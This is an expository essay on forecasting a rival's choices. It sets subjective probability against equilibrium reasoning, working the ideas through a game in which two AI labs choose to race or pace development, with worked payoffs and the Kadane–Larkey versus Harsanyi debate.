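# Subjective probabilities versus equilibrium reasoning for predicting other actors' choices

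## Two ways to put a rival's choice into a forecast

Subjective probability and equilibrium reasoning are two ways to forecast what another actor will do when that actor is also making forecasts. Subjective probability belongs to decision analysis, the study of how a single decision maker should choose under uncertainty. The forecaster judges how likely each of the rival's actions is and works from those probabilities. Equilibrium reasoning belongs to game theory, the study of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do. The forecaster accepts only probabilities that fit the rival's own reasoning, including its reasoning about everyone else. For the same rival, the two approaches can lead to different probabilities and different recommended actions.

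AI companies faced this problem publicly in September 2026. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) relayed a report that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees the company might slow its most advanced work together with other labs, but that it was unclear whether all of them would agree. In the same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Both men based a policy on a forecast of someone else's policy, though only Bessent was nearly certain of the forecast. Their rivals had the same difficulty. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement from July, 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

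### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, must each choose between racing and pacing. Racing is developing AI as fast as possible. Pacing is slowing development so that safety work can keep up, which need not mean stopping. Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and says that model training would continue. The labs choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The table gives the labs' payoffs, with Lab A's first. Each payoff is a number for how much a lab values an outcome, taking into account profit, position and the risk of disaster.

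| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lab A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Lab A does not know what B will do, so it needs a subjective probability: a number for how strongly it believes that B will pace. Such a number has to obey the rules of probability, but it need not match any known frequency, and for a decision that B has never faced before there is no frequency to match. Call it *p*. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For lab A,

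- pacing gives 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*;
- racing gives 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

Pacing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above 2/3. At *p* = 0.6, lab A expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it should race. At *p* = 0.7, it expects 2.8 from pacing and 2.7 from racing, so it should pace. The threshold is above one half because pacing against a rival that races loses 2 points (0 instead of 2), while racing against a rival that paces loses only 1 (3 instead of 4). Lab A should therefore pace only if it thinks its rival is more than twice as likely to pace as to race.

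A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what one believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. This game has three equilibria. In the first, both labs pace, and a lab that switched to racing would see its payoff drop from 4 to 3. In the second, both race, and a lab that switched to pacing would drop from 2 to 0. In the third, each lab paces with probability 2/3 and expects 8/3 (about 2.67) from either action, so it can't gain by changing. Both labs then pace in 4/9 of cases, both race in 1/9, and one races alone in 4/9.

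It is hard to picture a company making decisions about a training run at random. Game theorists disagree about what such mixed strategies describe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an alternative reading in which the probabilities are the opponents' uncertainty about a player's choice. On that reading, each lab believes the other will pace with probability 2/3. This belief is delicate, since a lab even slightly more confident than that will pace for certain. It is also an odd forecast, because B's probability of pacing comes from A's payoffs. If lab A's payoff from racing alone were 3.5 instead of 3, A would be indifferent only at *p* = 0.8, and in the third equilibrium lab B would pace more often even though its own payoffs hadn't changed.

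The game is similar to the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare alone. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, and the threshold is one half. The forecast matters in these games because neither action is best in every case. If the lone racer's payoff rose from 3 to 5, racing would be better for lab A whether B paced or raced, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma, and A could choose without predicting B's choice.

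Whether real labs are in a game of this kind depends largely on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is high, only joint restraint is an equilibrium. In between, both are, and the two-lab game is a sketch of this middle range. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have the same pattern. If players must commit to always developing safely or always unsafely, both-safe and both-unsafe are each equilibria as long as the chance that disaster wipes out an unsafe developer's winnings is between about 0.52 and 0.92. At a chance of 0.6,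 a player in that experiment should choose safety if its rival does so with probability above roughly 0.68, which happens to be close to the 2/3 used here.

### Lab B as a chance node or a decision node

An analyst who draws lab A's problem as a tree can use two kinds of branching point. At a chance node, the outcome is drawn from probabilities the modeler supplies. At a decision node, an actor picks the option that best serves its goals. The modeler's choice between them can be contentious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to people who picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what the builders do, which in a tree would mean using decision nodes where these people use a chance node.

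The decision analyst makes lab A's choice a decision node and lab B's a chance node, then assigns the probability *p*. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the underlying view that other people's acts are, "like chance events, natural disasters and acts of God", facts about which one has degrees of belief. The game theorist makes both choices decision nodes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player then judges how likely an outcome is by working out how the others will reason, given their payoffs and rationality.

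Suppose lab A settles on *p* = 0.6 and therefore plans to race. A game theorist asks what B would have to believe for that forecast to make sense. B will pace only if it thinks A will pace with probability above 2/3. If B knows A's forecast and knows that A acts sensibly on its forecasts, B will expect A to race and will race too, so A should have said 0. If A starts from 0.7 instead, it plans to pace, and by the same reasoning B will pace too, so A should have said 1. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the payoffs, the labs' rationality and their forecasts of each other are all common knowledge, then *p* can only be 0, 2/3 or 1.

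The decision analyst can reasonably reply that B does not know A's forecast. Lab A may be unsure how B has read its public statements, and may put the chance that B is confident enough to pace at 60%. Then *p* = 0.6, and neither lab has reasoned badly. Rationality alone rules out neither action, since each is a best response to some belief that a sensible rival could hold. The analyst can also consider B's motives. Stalnaker goes on to say that other people's utilities matter as information that helps to predict them. Both sides can therefore ask what B wants and thinks, but they disagree about whether the answer must satisfy the equilibrium condition. This was already the issue when Kadane and Larkey (1982) took the analyst's side in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* and the game theorist John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*.

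Modelling B's choice as a chance node makes it easy to put the same probability of pacing on both branches of A's tree, but the probabilities should differ if B can see what A does before choosing. A rational B would answer pacing with pacing (for 4 rather than 3) and racing with racing (for 2 rather than 0), so lab A would get 4 by pacing and 2 by racing. A more sceptical analyst might be sure that B would answer racing with racing, but give only a 0.6 probability that B would answer pacing with pacing. Pacing is then worth 2.4 to lab A and racing is worth 2, and the threshold for choosing pacing falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If the analyst had used 0.6 on both branches, they would have told lab A to race.

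Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study an extreme form of the mistake, in which a firm weighs further development as if its rival's technology will stay at its current level. In their model, when firms see each other's progress perfectly and their rationality is common knowledge, competition never pushes the technology past the point where this mistaken firm would stop. Visibility was also one of Amodei's aims in September. The one step Anthropic took alone was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which he presented as the way to make any promise to pace development verifiable.

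### Which equilibrium?

Common knowledge narrowed the forecast to three values, two of them opposites, but gave no basis for choosing among them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the equilibrium concept "loses much of its appeal" when a game has several equilibria, because predicting any one of them requires some process that leads all the players to expect the same one.

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two reasonable tests for picking an equilibrium, and in the two-lab game the tests disagree. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that everyone prefers. Each lab gets 4 if both pace and 2 if both race, so under this test they pace. Risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is safer when a player has little idea what the other will do. A lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

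Talking beforehand would plausibly settle the matter in the encyclopedia's stag hunt, since a hunter who means to go after hare gains nothing from sending the other after the deer. But a lab that means to race gets 3 if the rival paces and only 2 if the rival races, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever its plans are, and the promise alone should not sway the rival very much. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, had a similar suspicion about the labs' appeals for a slowdown. Curi and colleagues quote his remark that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

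The forecaster therefore has to weigh the equilibria using evidence from outside the payoff table, such as the labs' past conduct, who trusts whom, and whether anyone can check what the labs are doing. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal points" for outcomes that stand out to the players for such reasons. A forecaster who uses this evidence to say that joint pacing is, for instance, twice as likely as joint racing is assigning subjective probabilities to equilibria rather than to actions.

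### Advising a lab, predicting a lab, predicting the outcome

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two hunters who have lost sight of each other, then poses two questions about one of them: what she should do and what she will do. An equilibrium can serve as an answer to either question, which is one reason people confuse them. Kadane and Larkey (1983) argue in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* that this confusion is often found in decision research and that poor testing of models lets it persist.

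An adviser to lab A needs A's payoffs and a value for *p*. The advice can be excellent even if B's reasoning is confused, as long as *p* reflects that confusion. *Negotiation Analysis*, a review of work on bargaining, notes that advice to one side need not assume that the other is fully rational in the game theorist's sense. Equilibrium is a poor substitute for *p* here, because the fact that joint pacing is an equilibrium gives A a reason to pace only if B will.

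To predict what lab B will do, a forecaster needs to know B's payoffs and B's beliefs about lab A. A's actual intentions matter only as far as B can detect them. A may be sincere about pacing and still face a racing rival, because B puts the chance that A is sincere at one half. A forecaster, unlike an adviser to B, must also allow for the possibility that B will act against its own interest.

An outside observer, such as a government deciding whether to prepare for a race, has to predict both labs' choices together, which requires a probability for each of the four cells of the table. A list of equilibria does not provide these probabilities. Wolpert and Bono point out in *Distribution-Valued Solution Concepts* that such a list implicitly assigns zero probability to every outcome outside it and does not specify how likely the equilibria are relative to one another.

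Suppose the observer is sure that the two labs will either both pace or both race, and thinks these outcomes equally likely. Each lab then paces with probability 1/2. Multiplying the labs' individual probabilities would give each combination of choices probability 1/4, and so put probability 1/2 on exactly one lab racing, which the observer believes impossible. The forecast therefore has to assign probabilities to the labs' choices jointly. Wolpert (2018) points out in *A Predictive Theory of Games* that players in such a forecast can appear not to be playing best responses, even though the observer assumes they are. Here, the best response to a rival that paces half the time is to race, yet the forecast has each lab pacing half the time. This happens because each lab knows what it expects of the other, but the observer doesn't know which expectation they share.

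Wolpert adds that turning a distribution into a single prediction depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose the observer gives 60% to joint pacing and 40% to joint racing. A newspaper that wants to report the most likely outcome should print that the labs will pace. A government that would be harmed ten times as much by an unforeseen race as by needless preparation should prepare for a race.

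## The case for assigning probabilities directly, and Harsanyi's objection

In the 1950s, decision theorists and game theorists treated uncertainty about nature and uncertainty about opponents as separate problems. According to *Assessing Strategic Risk* (Aumann and Dreze, 2005), these theorists advised people to assign personal probabilities and maximize expected payoff when facing the weather, but to look for an equilibrium when facing an opponent. The case for assigning probabilities directly is that the first method also works for opponents.

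### A rival's action as an uncertain event

The argument starts from the claim that lab B's choice is just another thing lab A does not know. In 1954 the statistician L. J. Savage showed how to derive probabilities for one-time events from a person's preferences among gambles. Roughly, a person's probability for an event is the number *p* at which they would be equally happy with a known chance *p* of winning a dollar or with winning a dollar if the event happens. The definition doesn't restrict the kind of event, so it seems to cover a rival's choice as well as a horse race.

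The next step in the argument is that coherence is the only constraint on these probabilities. Kadane's *Principles of Uncertainty* introduces coherence as a way to avoid being a sure loser. Suppose lab A would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if B paces, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if B races. Anyone who sold it both tickets would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, whatever B did. Coherence rules out those prices but permits 60 and 40 cents, or 5 and 95.

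Once a decision maker has assigned probabilities, she only has to calculate which choice has the highest expected payoff. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Banks gives the example of Daphne, who wants to buy a rare book whose owner has set a secret reserve price. Suppose the book is worth $200 to her and she thinks the reserve is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $200. A higher bid is more likely to succeed but leaves her less profit, and the best compromise is $150, which gives her an even chance of gaining $50. If she instead faces a sealed bid from a rival, Apollo, and has the same beliefs about it, the calculation is the same and she should still bid $150. She needs to know what the book is worth to her and how likely each bid is to win, but she does not need to show that Apollo's bid is a best response to hers.

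Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey took this position in a 1982 paper in *Management Science*. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, summarize it as supporting one side with an expected-utility model, treating the other side's decision as uncertain, and helping the first side assess the probabilities. Equilibria are then one possible source of the first side's beliefs, but the resulting forecast need not be an equilibrium itself. Lab A might think there is a 40% chance that B's leaders expect the equilibrium in which both labs pace, and so will pace; a 30% chance that they expect the one in which both race, and so will race; and a 30% chance that internal politics will decide the matter, in which case B is as likely to pace as not. The probability that B paces is then *p* = 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so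 A should race.

### Betting on a rival's move

The claim that Savage's definition covers rivals has a problem, because a bet on a rival's move, unlike a bet on rain, can affect the outcome. A rival who knows about the bet may play differently. Aumann and Dreze give an example in which two players each choose "low" or "high" (the labels are added here). They get 1 each if both choose low, 7 each if both choose high, and nothing if they differ, so both should obviously choose high. If each player also has a side bet that pays 8 when the other chooses low, two low choices are worth 9 to each player, while two high choices are still worth 7. The bets do not change what either player gains by switching actions, so the equilibria stay the same. But Harsanyi and Selten's theory now selects the equilibrium where both choose low, so bets meant to measure what each player expected have changed what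 it is sensible to expect.

Aumann and Dreze repair the definition by having the player compare its real options with lotteries over the game's possible outcomes. In the two-lab game, if lab A paces, either both labs pace or A paces alone. Suppose a lottery gives A the first outcome with a known chance *x* and the second otherwise. If A would be indifferent between pacing and this lottery when *x* is 0.7, then its probability that B will pace is 0.7. Aumann and Dreze prove that a player whose preferences among such lotteries meet the usual consistency conditions acts as if it had a probability for each of the rival's strategies and maximized expected payoff, even if the rival doesn't play well.

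They concede that actually offering A this choice would also change the game, so A can only imagine making the comparison. I think that limitation is acceptable for an adviser, who can ask a client to imagine things. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hoped to infer a lab's beliefs about its rivals from its bets.

### Harsanyi's objection

In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, his response to Kadane and Larkey, Harsanyi argued that a solution concept such as Nash equilibrium is an attempt to define exactly what it means to act rationally in a game where all the players expect each other to act rationally. Rejecting such concepts, he wrote, "amounts to throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be.

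This would be a mistake. Someone who knows that a coin has two heads should not give heads a probability of 1/2, even though 1/2 is coherent. Similarly, in the version of the lab game where racing alone yields 5, racing is better for B whatever A does. A forecaster who says that B is certainly rational and that *p* is 0.6 has failed to use something they claim to know.

The decision analyst can agree with all of that, and reply that ordinary probability already takes care of it. If lab A is 90% sure that B is rational, and thinks an irrational B would pace half the time, then *p* is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The information about B's rationality has gone in as a belief, with a weight that reflects how sure A is of it. In the original game this information does not help, because a rational B could do either. There Harsanyi has to rely on the other half of his premise, that the players *expect*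 each other to be rational, and his objection is only as strong as what follows from that. (To get all the way to equilibrium takes further assumptions about what the players know of each other's beliefs.)

Harsanyi also made a much weaker claim, that even when players don't expect complete rationality from each other, game theory can help them "heuristically to formulate reasonable expectations" about what the others will do. The 0.55 forecast above used equilibria in just this way. Harsanyi would still start from the equilibrium and look for reasons to depart from it, while Kadane and Larkey would start from whatever the forecaster believes. Myerson (1992) defends Harsanyi's starting point. He accepts that people often violate the axioms of rational choice and that multiple equilibria limit what game theory can predict, but he thinks social analysis needs more than a rejection of rational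 models.

Both sides called themselves Bayesians, which makes the argument confusing. Harsanyi had built the standard theory of games in which players are uncertain about each other's attributes. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* explains that equilibrium in this theory requires the players' beliefs about those attributes to be consistent with a common prior, as though chance had drawn the attributes from one distribution. Under a common prior, beliefs differ only because people have received different information. In *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, Spohn (1982) argued from what he called a "puristic Bayesian position" and found Harsanyi's theory closer in spirit to game theory than to decision theory.

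I think the disagreement is about whether coherence is enough to make probabilities rational. Harsanyi (1983), in *Bayesian decision theory, subjective and objective probabilities, and acceptance of empirical hypotheses*, wanted rational criteria for choosing prior probabilities in general, not just in games. Someone with his view would see an equilibrium condition as one more sensible restriction on priors. Kadane, Levi and colleagues (2011), in *Elicitation for games*, judge rational behavior by standard Bayesian theory and would add further principles "only reluctantly", so someone who shares their view would see an equilibrium condition as a claim about other people that might be false.

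The exchange ended quickly: Kadane and Larkey's reply and Harsanyi's rejoinder fit on two pages. In 1983 the journal printed three notes on the dispute in one issue. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* called the two orientations "virtually first cousins" but warned managers that their differences were substantive. Roth (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, brought in experimental and other empirical results. This was useful because Harsanyi's fallback claim is partly about how well the theory predicts. Rothkopf (1983), in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, focused on bidding and described two models in which rational analysis is only one of the influences on competitors. The next issue carried Kadane and Larkey's second paper, on the confusion of is and ought, with a comment by the economist Martin Shubik.

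### The regress

In a 1991 textbook passage that Banks quotes, Roger Myerson gives a different argument for equilibrium, which is that direct assessment is impossible. To judge what B will do, A imagines itself in B's position and finds that B can't decide until B has judged what A will do. So A cannot predict B without knowing what an intelligent person would expect of A, which is "the problem that he started with". Myerson concludes that A has to give up direct assessment and solve everyone's problem at once.

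That conclusion seems too strong to me. A can stop the regress wherever its information runs out. Suppose A has no idea what probability B assigns to A pacing, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. B will pace only if that probability is above 2/3, so A's probability that B will pace is 1/3. If A has reason to think B's probability is between 0.6 and 1, the same calculation gives about 0.83. Rios and colleagues recommend stopping with a direct judgment or a deliberately uninformative distribution at the last level. The last judgment still matters a great deal, since here it changed the advice from racing to pacing.

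### Raiffa's asymmetry

Howard Raiffa, who co-wrote *Games and Decisions* (1957), one of the first major books on game theory, approached the problem by advising one side on what was rational and describing how the other side was likely to behave. Zeckhauser (2017), in *Howard Raiffa and Our Responsibility to Rationality*, presents this as ordinary decision analysis applied to negotiation, with chance nodes representing other people's decisions instead of economic developments or medical outcomes. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a negotiator deciding whether to keep talking or break off. Advice on what the negotiator should do is prescriptive, but it requires a description of what the others might do.

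The asymmetry follows from the adviser's job, though treating only our side as reasoning can look like a double standard. An adviser can influence the client's choice and so has a reason to improve it, but only has to predict the rival's choice correctly. If B's board has approved every release on schedule for three years, lab A's adviser should use that record, whether or not keeping to the schedule is B's best response. Equilibrium analysis treats both labs alike, and Rios and colleagues list its failure to give "partisan advice" among their criticisms of game theory.

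The approach is weaker when the rival also has an adviser. Suppose each lab's adviser looks at the other lab's mixed record, puts the chance of pacing at 1/2, and recommends racing. Both labs race, so each adviser gave even odds to a choice the other adviser had already rejected. Neither made a logical error. But if lab A's adviser learns that lab B is getting the same kind of advice from the same kind of record, B's past behavior is no longer the best guide to its next move, and the forecast should shift towards racing. The forecast then depends on Harsanyi's information about what the players expect of each other, in the form of a fact about how B makes decisions.

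### Are the probabilities arbitrary?

The usual complaint about direct probabilities is that nobody can say where they come from. Two reasonable people may assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8 to the same move by lab B, and both can be coherent. Kadane and colleagues say that subjective Bayesians are often asked where the probabilities in games come from, and answer that an analyst obtains probabilities for an opponent's moves the same way as for any other uncertain event. That is a fair answer to someone who accepts expert probabilities about, for example, oil wells or drug trials, but it doesn't help with someone who distrusts those too.

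Raiffa's experience gives some reason to distrust experts' probability judgments. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, he and his colleagues collected judgments from experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The ranges these experts gave should have contained the true value half the time, but did so about a third of the time. They were estimating quantities in their own field, and I would not expect them to do better on a competitor's secret plans. When critics complained about building an elaborate theory on such poor inputs, Savage answered, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void." Raiffa's team learned to ask for the same judgment in more than one way and to confront the expert with any contradictions, which made the expert think harder.

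Equilibrium analysis also rests partly on uncertain judgments. The analyst has to estimate the rival's payoffs, decide that the players share a prior, and choose among the equilibria if there are several. This can even take more judgments than assigning probabilities directly. *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a paper on attacks by employees, counts the probability distributions needed for a basic game in which *n* players move at once. Advising a single player takes *n* − 1 distributions, one for each opponent, while Bayesian game theory takes *n*(*n* − 1). For five labs, the totals are 4 and 20.

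Requiring rational criteria, as Harsanyi wants, does not remove the arbitrariness either. One criterion he discusses is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. If the possibilities are pacing and racing, the principle gives *p* = 1/2. If the analyst instead lists pacing, racing openly and racing in secret, it gives *p* = 1/3. Lab A should race in both cases, but with a threshold of 0.4 the two lists would have led to different advice.

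Often the exact number doesn't matter much. Lab A should race whether the probability is 0.2 or 0.5, so two advisers who disagree about which is right can still agree that it should race. Near the threshold the choice depends on the number, but a small error reduces the expected payoff only slightly. If the right probability is 0.7, for example, the expected payoff from racing is only 0.1 lower than from not racing.

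The complaint still holds as a point about accuracy. A lab that is certain its rival will pace, because its own chief executive had a good feeling at a dinner, can have coherent beliefs that could still be badly wrong. Coherence protects the lab from accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but not from misjudging its rival. The decision-analytic argument therefore shows that direct probabilities are a legitimate input to a decision, but their accuracy as forecasts has to be checked against what rivals do.

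### Does one number hide the rival's response?

Simple risk assessments multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. El-Amine (2021), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, points out that this fails when an adversary can see and respond to the decision maker's action, because the probability must then be conditional on that action. He adds that analysts often ignore this, even at the highest levels of national security.

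The objection is correct about a single probability, but direct assessment can use several. The sceptical analyst in the two-lab game used two, one for each action that B might see lab A take. Kadane and colleagues explicitly allow for this kind of dependence between one's act and the uncertain state, and they describe it as the only relaxation of the standard theory that matters for their treatment of games.

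Dependence can also arise when neither lab sees the other's choice. If both have read the same alarming safety test results, A's inclination to pace is evidence that B is inclined the same way. An outside forecaster should use that evidence, but decision theorists disagree about whether A should count it as a reason to pace, since A's pacing would not change what B has read.

Assigning probabilities directly becomes impractical as the number of possible actions grows. Two actions require only two conditional probabilities, which a person can sensibly think about. El-Amine considers a defender and an attacker who each divide their resources, in tenths, among several targets. There are 11 ways to do this with two targets and 1,001 with five. With five targets, the defender needs a probability for each of 1,001 attacks against each of 1,001 defenses, or just over a million in all. Nobody can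 judge that many one at a time, so the defender has to compute them from a smaller set of judgments about what the attacker wants and believes, as in adversarial risk analysis.

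## What a rival's rationality does and does not imply

Harsanyi accused Kadane and Larkey of ignoring the information that players are rational and expect each other to be. Between 1984 and 1995, game theorists worked out how much that information helps a forecaster by adding assumptions one at a time and proving what follows from each. Rationality restricts forecasts less than Harsanyi's remark suggests, and most of the extra precision comes from assumptions about what the players believe.

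### Rationality alone

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows if the players' rationality is common knowledge and nothing else is assumed about their beliefs. A rational player chooses a best response to some belief about the others, so the analyst can cross out any action that is not a best response to any belief. Players who know that their rivals are rational give those actions probability zero. Other actions may then no longer be best responses to any remaining belief, so the analyst crosses them out too and repeats the process until no more can be removed. The remaining actions are called rationalizable.

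In the two-lab game, the analyst cannot eliminate either action, because each is a best response on one side of the 2/3 threshold. All four outcomes remain possible, including the one where A paces and B races. Lab A may pace because it expects B to pace, and it may expect this because it thinks B expects A to pace, and so on. Lab B may race because it expects A to race and thinks A expects B to race, and so on. Both lines of reasoning are consistent at every level. A makes no logical mistake, but it gets 0 because it misjudges which line of reasoning B is following.

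Bernheim argues that rationality alone gives no reason to discard any rationalizable action, and that a rational player need not choose a Nash equilibrium strategy. So in this game, Harsanyi's information, that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational, does not rule out any value of *p*.

### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Knowing B's payoffs and that B is rational is much more informative if a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3. Pacing is then irrational whatever B believes, so a forecaster who is certain of both has to set *p* at 0.

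Suppose instead that only lab A gets 5 for racing alone, while B still gets 3. A will race. B should race too, but only if it realizes that A will, which requires B to know A's payoffs and to believe that A is rational. A forecaster who is sure that B is rational can still give it a 30% chance of pacing, if they think there is a 30% chance that B has misread A badly enough to expect A to pace. In more complicated games, each further round of crossing out options requires another assumption about what the players know about each other's knowledge, so a forecaster has more assumptions to doubt.

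Doubt about a rival's payoffs does not always justify expecting it to pace. In the earlier game where both labs seem to get 5 for racing alone, suppose there is a 40% chance that a given lab values this outcome at only 3, because its leaders dread the consequences. Each lab knows its own value but not its rival's, and the two values are independent. A lab with the lower value paces only if it gives its rival more than a 2/3 chance of pacing, but a rational rival paces at most 40% of the time, since it always races if its value is 5. If the 40% is common knowledge, neither lab paces and *p* is 0 again. If the chance of the lower value is 70%, pacing becomes possible. At 40%, a forecaster who defends a *p* of 0.3 has to doubt the labs' rationality, doubt that they know the odds about each other, or think it likely that both have the lower value together.

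### Adding a common prior

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, accepts the decision analyst's premise that probabilities apply to everything, including a rival's choice. In his model, a state of the world specifies everything that any player might be unsure about, including what each player does. Every player has a prior over the states and learns something that rules some of them out. A player is rational if they take the action with the highest expected payoff given the states that remain. Aumann also assumes a common prior, so players can disagree only because they have learned different things. He proves that if every player is rational in every state, the probabilities of the joint actions form a correlated equilibrium.

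A correlated equilibrium can be described using an imaginary mediator who draws a joint action from a known probability distribution and tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player, after hearing its part, wants to depart from it, given that the others follow theirs. The distribution is an outside observer's forecast, and each player's part is the action that its own information leads it to take, so no real mediator or coin flip is needed.

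Aumann calls the theorem "embarrassingly easy to prove". Lab A may know far more than its own action, such as test results or gossip about B. But if A is rational, then whenever its information leads it to pace, pacing is its best response given that information. Pacing must then also be best on average over all those cases, and correlated equilibrium requires only that it be best on average.

Suppose a forecast for the two-lab game assigns probability *a* to both labs pacing, *b* to only A pacing, *c* to only B pacing and *d* to both racing.

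- When A paces, its expected payoff is proportional to 4*a*, and switching to racing would give 3*a* + 2*b*. Pacing is a best response only if *a* is at least 2*b*.
- When A races, its expected payoff is proportional to 3*c* + 2*d*, and switching to pacing would give 4*c*. Racing is a best response only if *c* is at most 2*d*.

The conditions for B are the same with *b* and *c* exchanged. So compared with either lab pacing alone, joint pacing has to be at least twice as likely and joint racing at least half as likely.

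Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about the labs gives each of the four outcomes a 25% chance. Under this forecast, a lab that paces should expect its rival to pace half the time. Pacing is then worth 2 and racing 2.5, so a rational lab would race. But the forecast gives each lab a 50% chance of pacing. The even spread is therefore inconsistent with rational labs that share the forecaster's prior, even though it seems to assume nothing.

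The conditions also limit the probability that exactly one lab races to at most 4/9, the same as in the equilibrium where each lab paces with probability 2/3. Under the even forecast, that probability is 1/2, which is too high. A forecast of 50% for joint pacing, 15% for each lab pacing alone and 20% for joint racing passes the test. Under this forecast, a lab that paces gives its rival a 77% chance of pacing, so it expects 3.08 from pacing and 2.77 from racing. A lab that races gives its rival a 43% chance of pacing, so it expects 2.43 from racing and 1.71 from pacing.

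In this second forecast, each lab paces with probability 0.65. When the labs' forecasts of each other were common knowledge, this probability could only be 0, 2/3 or 1. It can be 0.65 here because lab A does not know whether B's forecast is 77% or 43%. Aumann calls such uncertainty about other people's beliefs "of the essence" in real situations, and objects to Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies because it does not allow for it.

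Some correlated equilibria are not averages of Nash equilibria. Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which each of two players can yield or stand firm. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both stand firm. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. A forecast that gives probability 1/3 to each outcome except both standing firm is a correlated equilibrium, and each player expects 5. No average of the Nash equilibria gives both players that much. An observer who considered only Nash equilibria and their averages would therefore reject a forecast that rational players could fulfil.

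### Betting against both labs at once

Aumann assumed the common prior. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, tried to derive it from coherence, the rule that a person should not accept bets that together guarantee a loss. They extended the rule from one person to a group by adding an observer who can bet with all the players at once.

A player's choice of action already reveals some bets it should be willing to accept. If lab A paces, it prefers the payoffs of pacing to those of racing, so it should accept the difference between them as a bet. Lab A gains 1 from this bet if B paces (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 if B races (0 instead of 2). Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if the observer has no combination of such bets that wins money in that outcome and never loses any in the others. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly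 when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability.

This result rules out no outcome in the two-lab game, since all four have a positive probability when each lab paces with probability 2/3. Testing the even forecast requires a stronger version, in which each lab also announces how likely its rival is to pace, given each action it might take itself, and accepts bets in either direction at those odds. The even forecast implies an announcement of 1/2 in every case. The observer can then arrange the following bets with each lab:

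- If the lab paces, it gets the bet revealed by its choice, plus an even-odds bet that costs it 1.5 if the rival paces and pays it 1.5 if the rival races. Altogether it loses 0.5 whatever the rival does.
- If the lab races, it gets an even-odds bet that pays it 0.25 if the rival paces and costs it 0.25 if the rival races.

| Outcome | Lab A's bets | Lab B's bets | Both labs together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
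| Both pace | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| A paces alone | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| B paces alone | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Both race | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

The labs jointly lose in every row. A lab that races has made no mistake by its own standards, since it has accepted a fair bet at its announced odds. But it gives even odds that its rival will pace, although a rival that announces the same odds has no good reason to pace. In effect, each lab is betting that the other will act foolishly.

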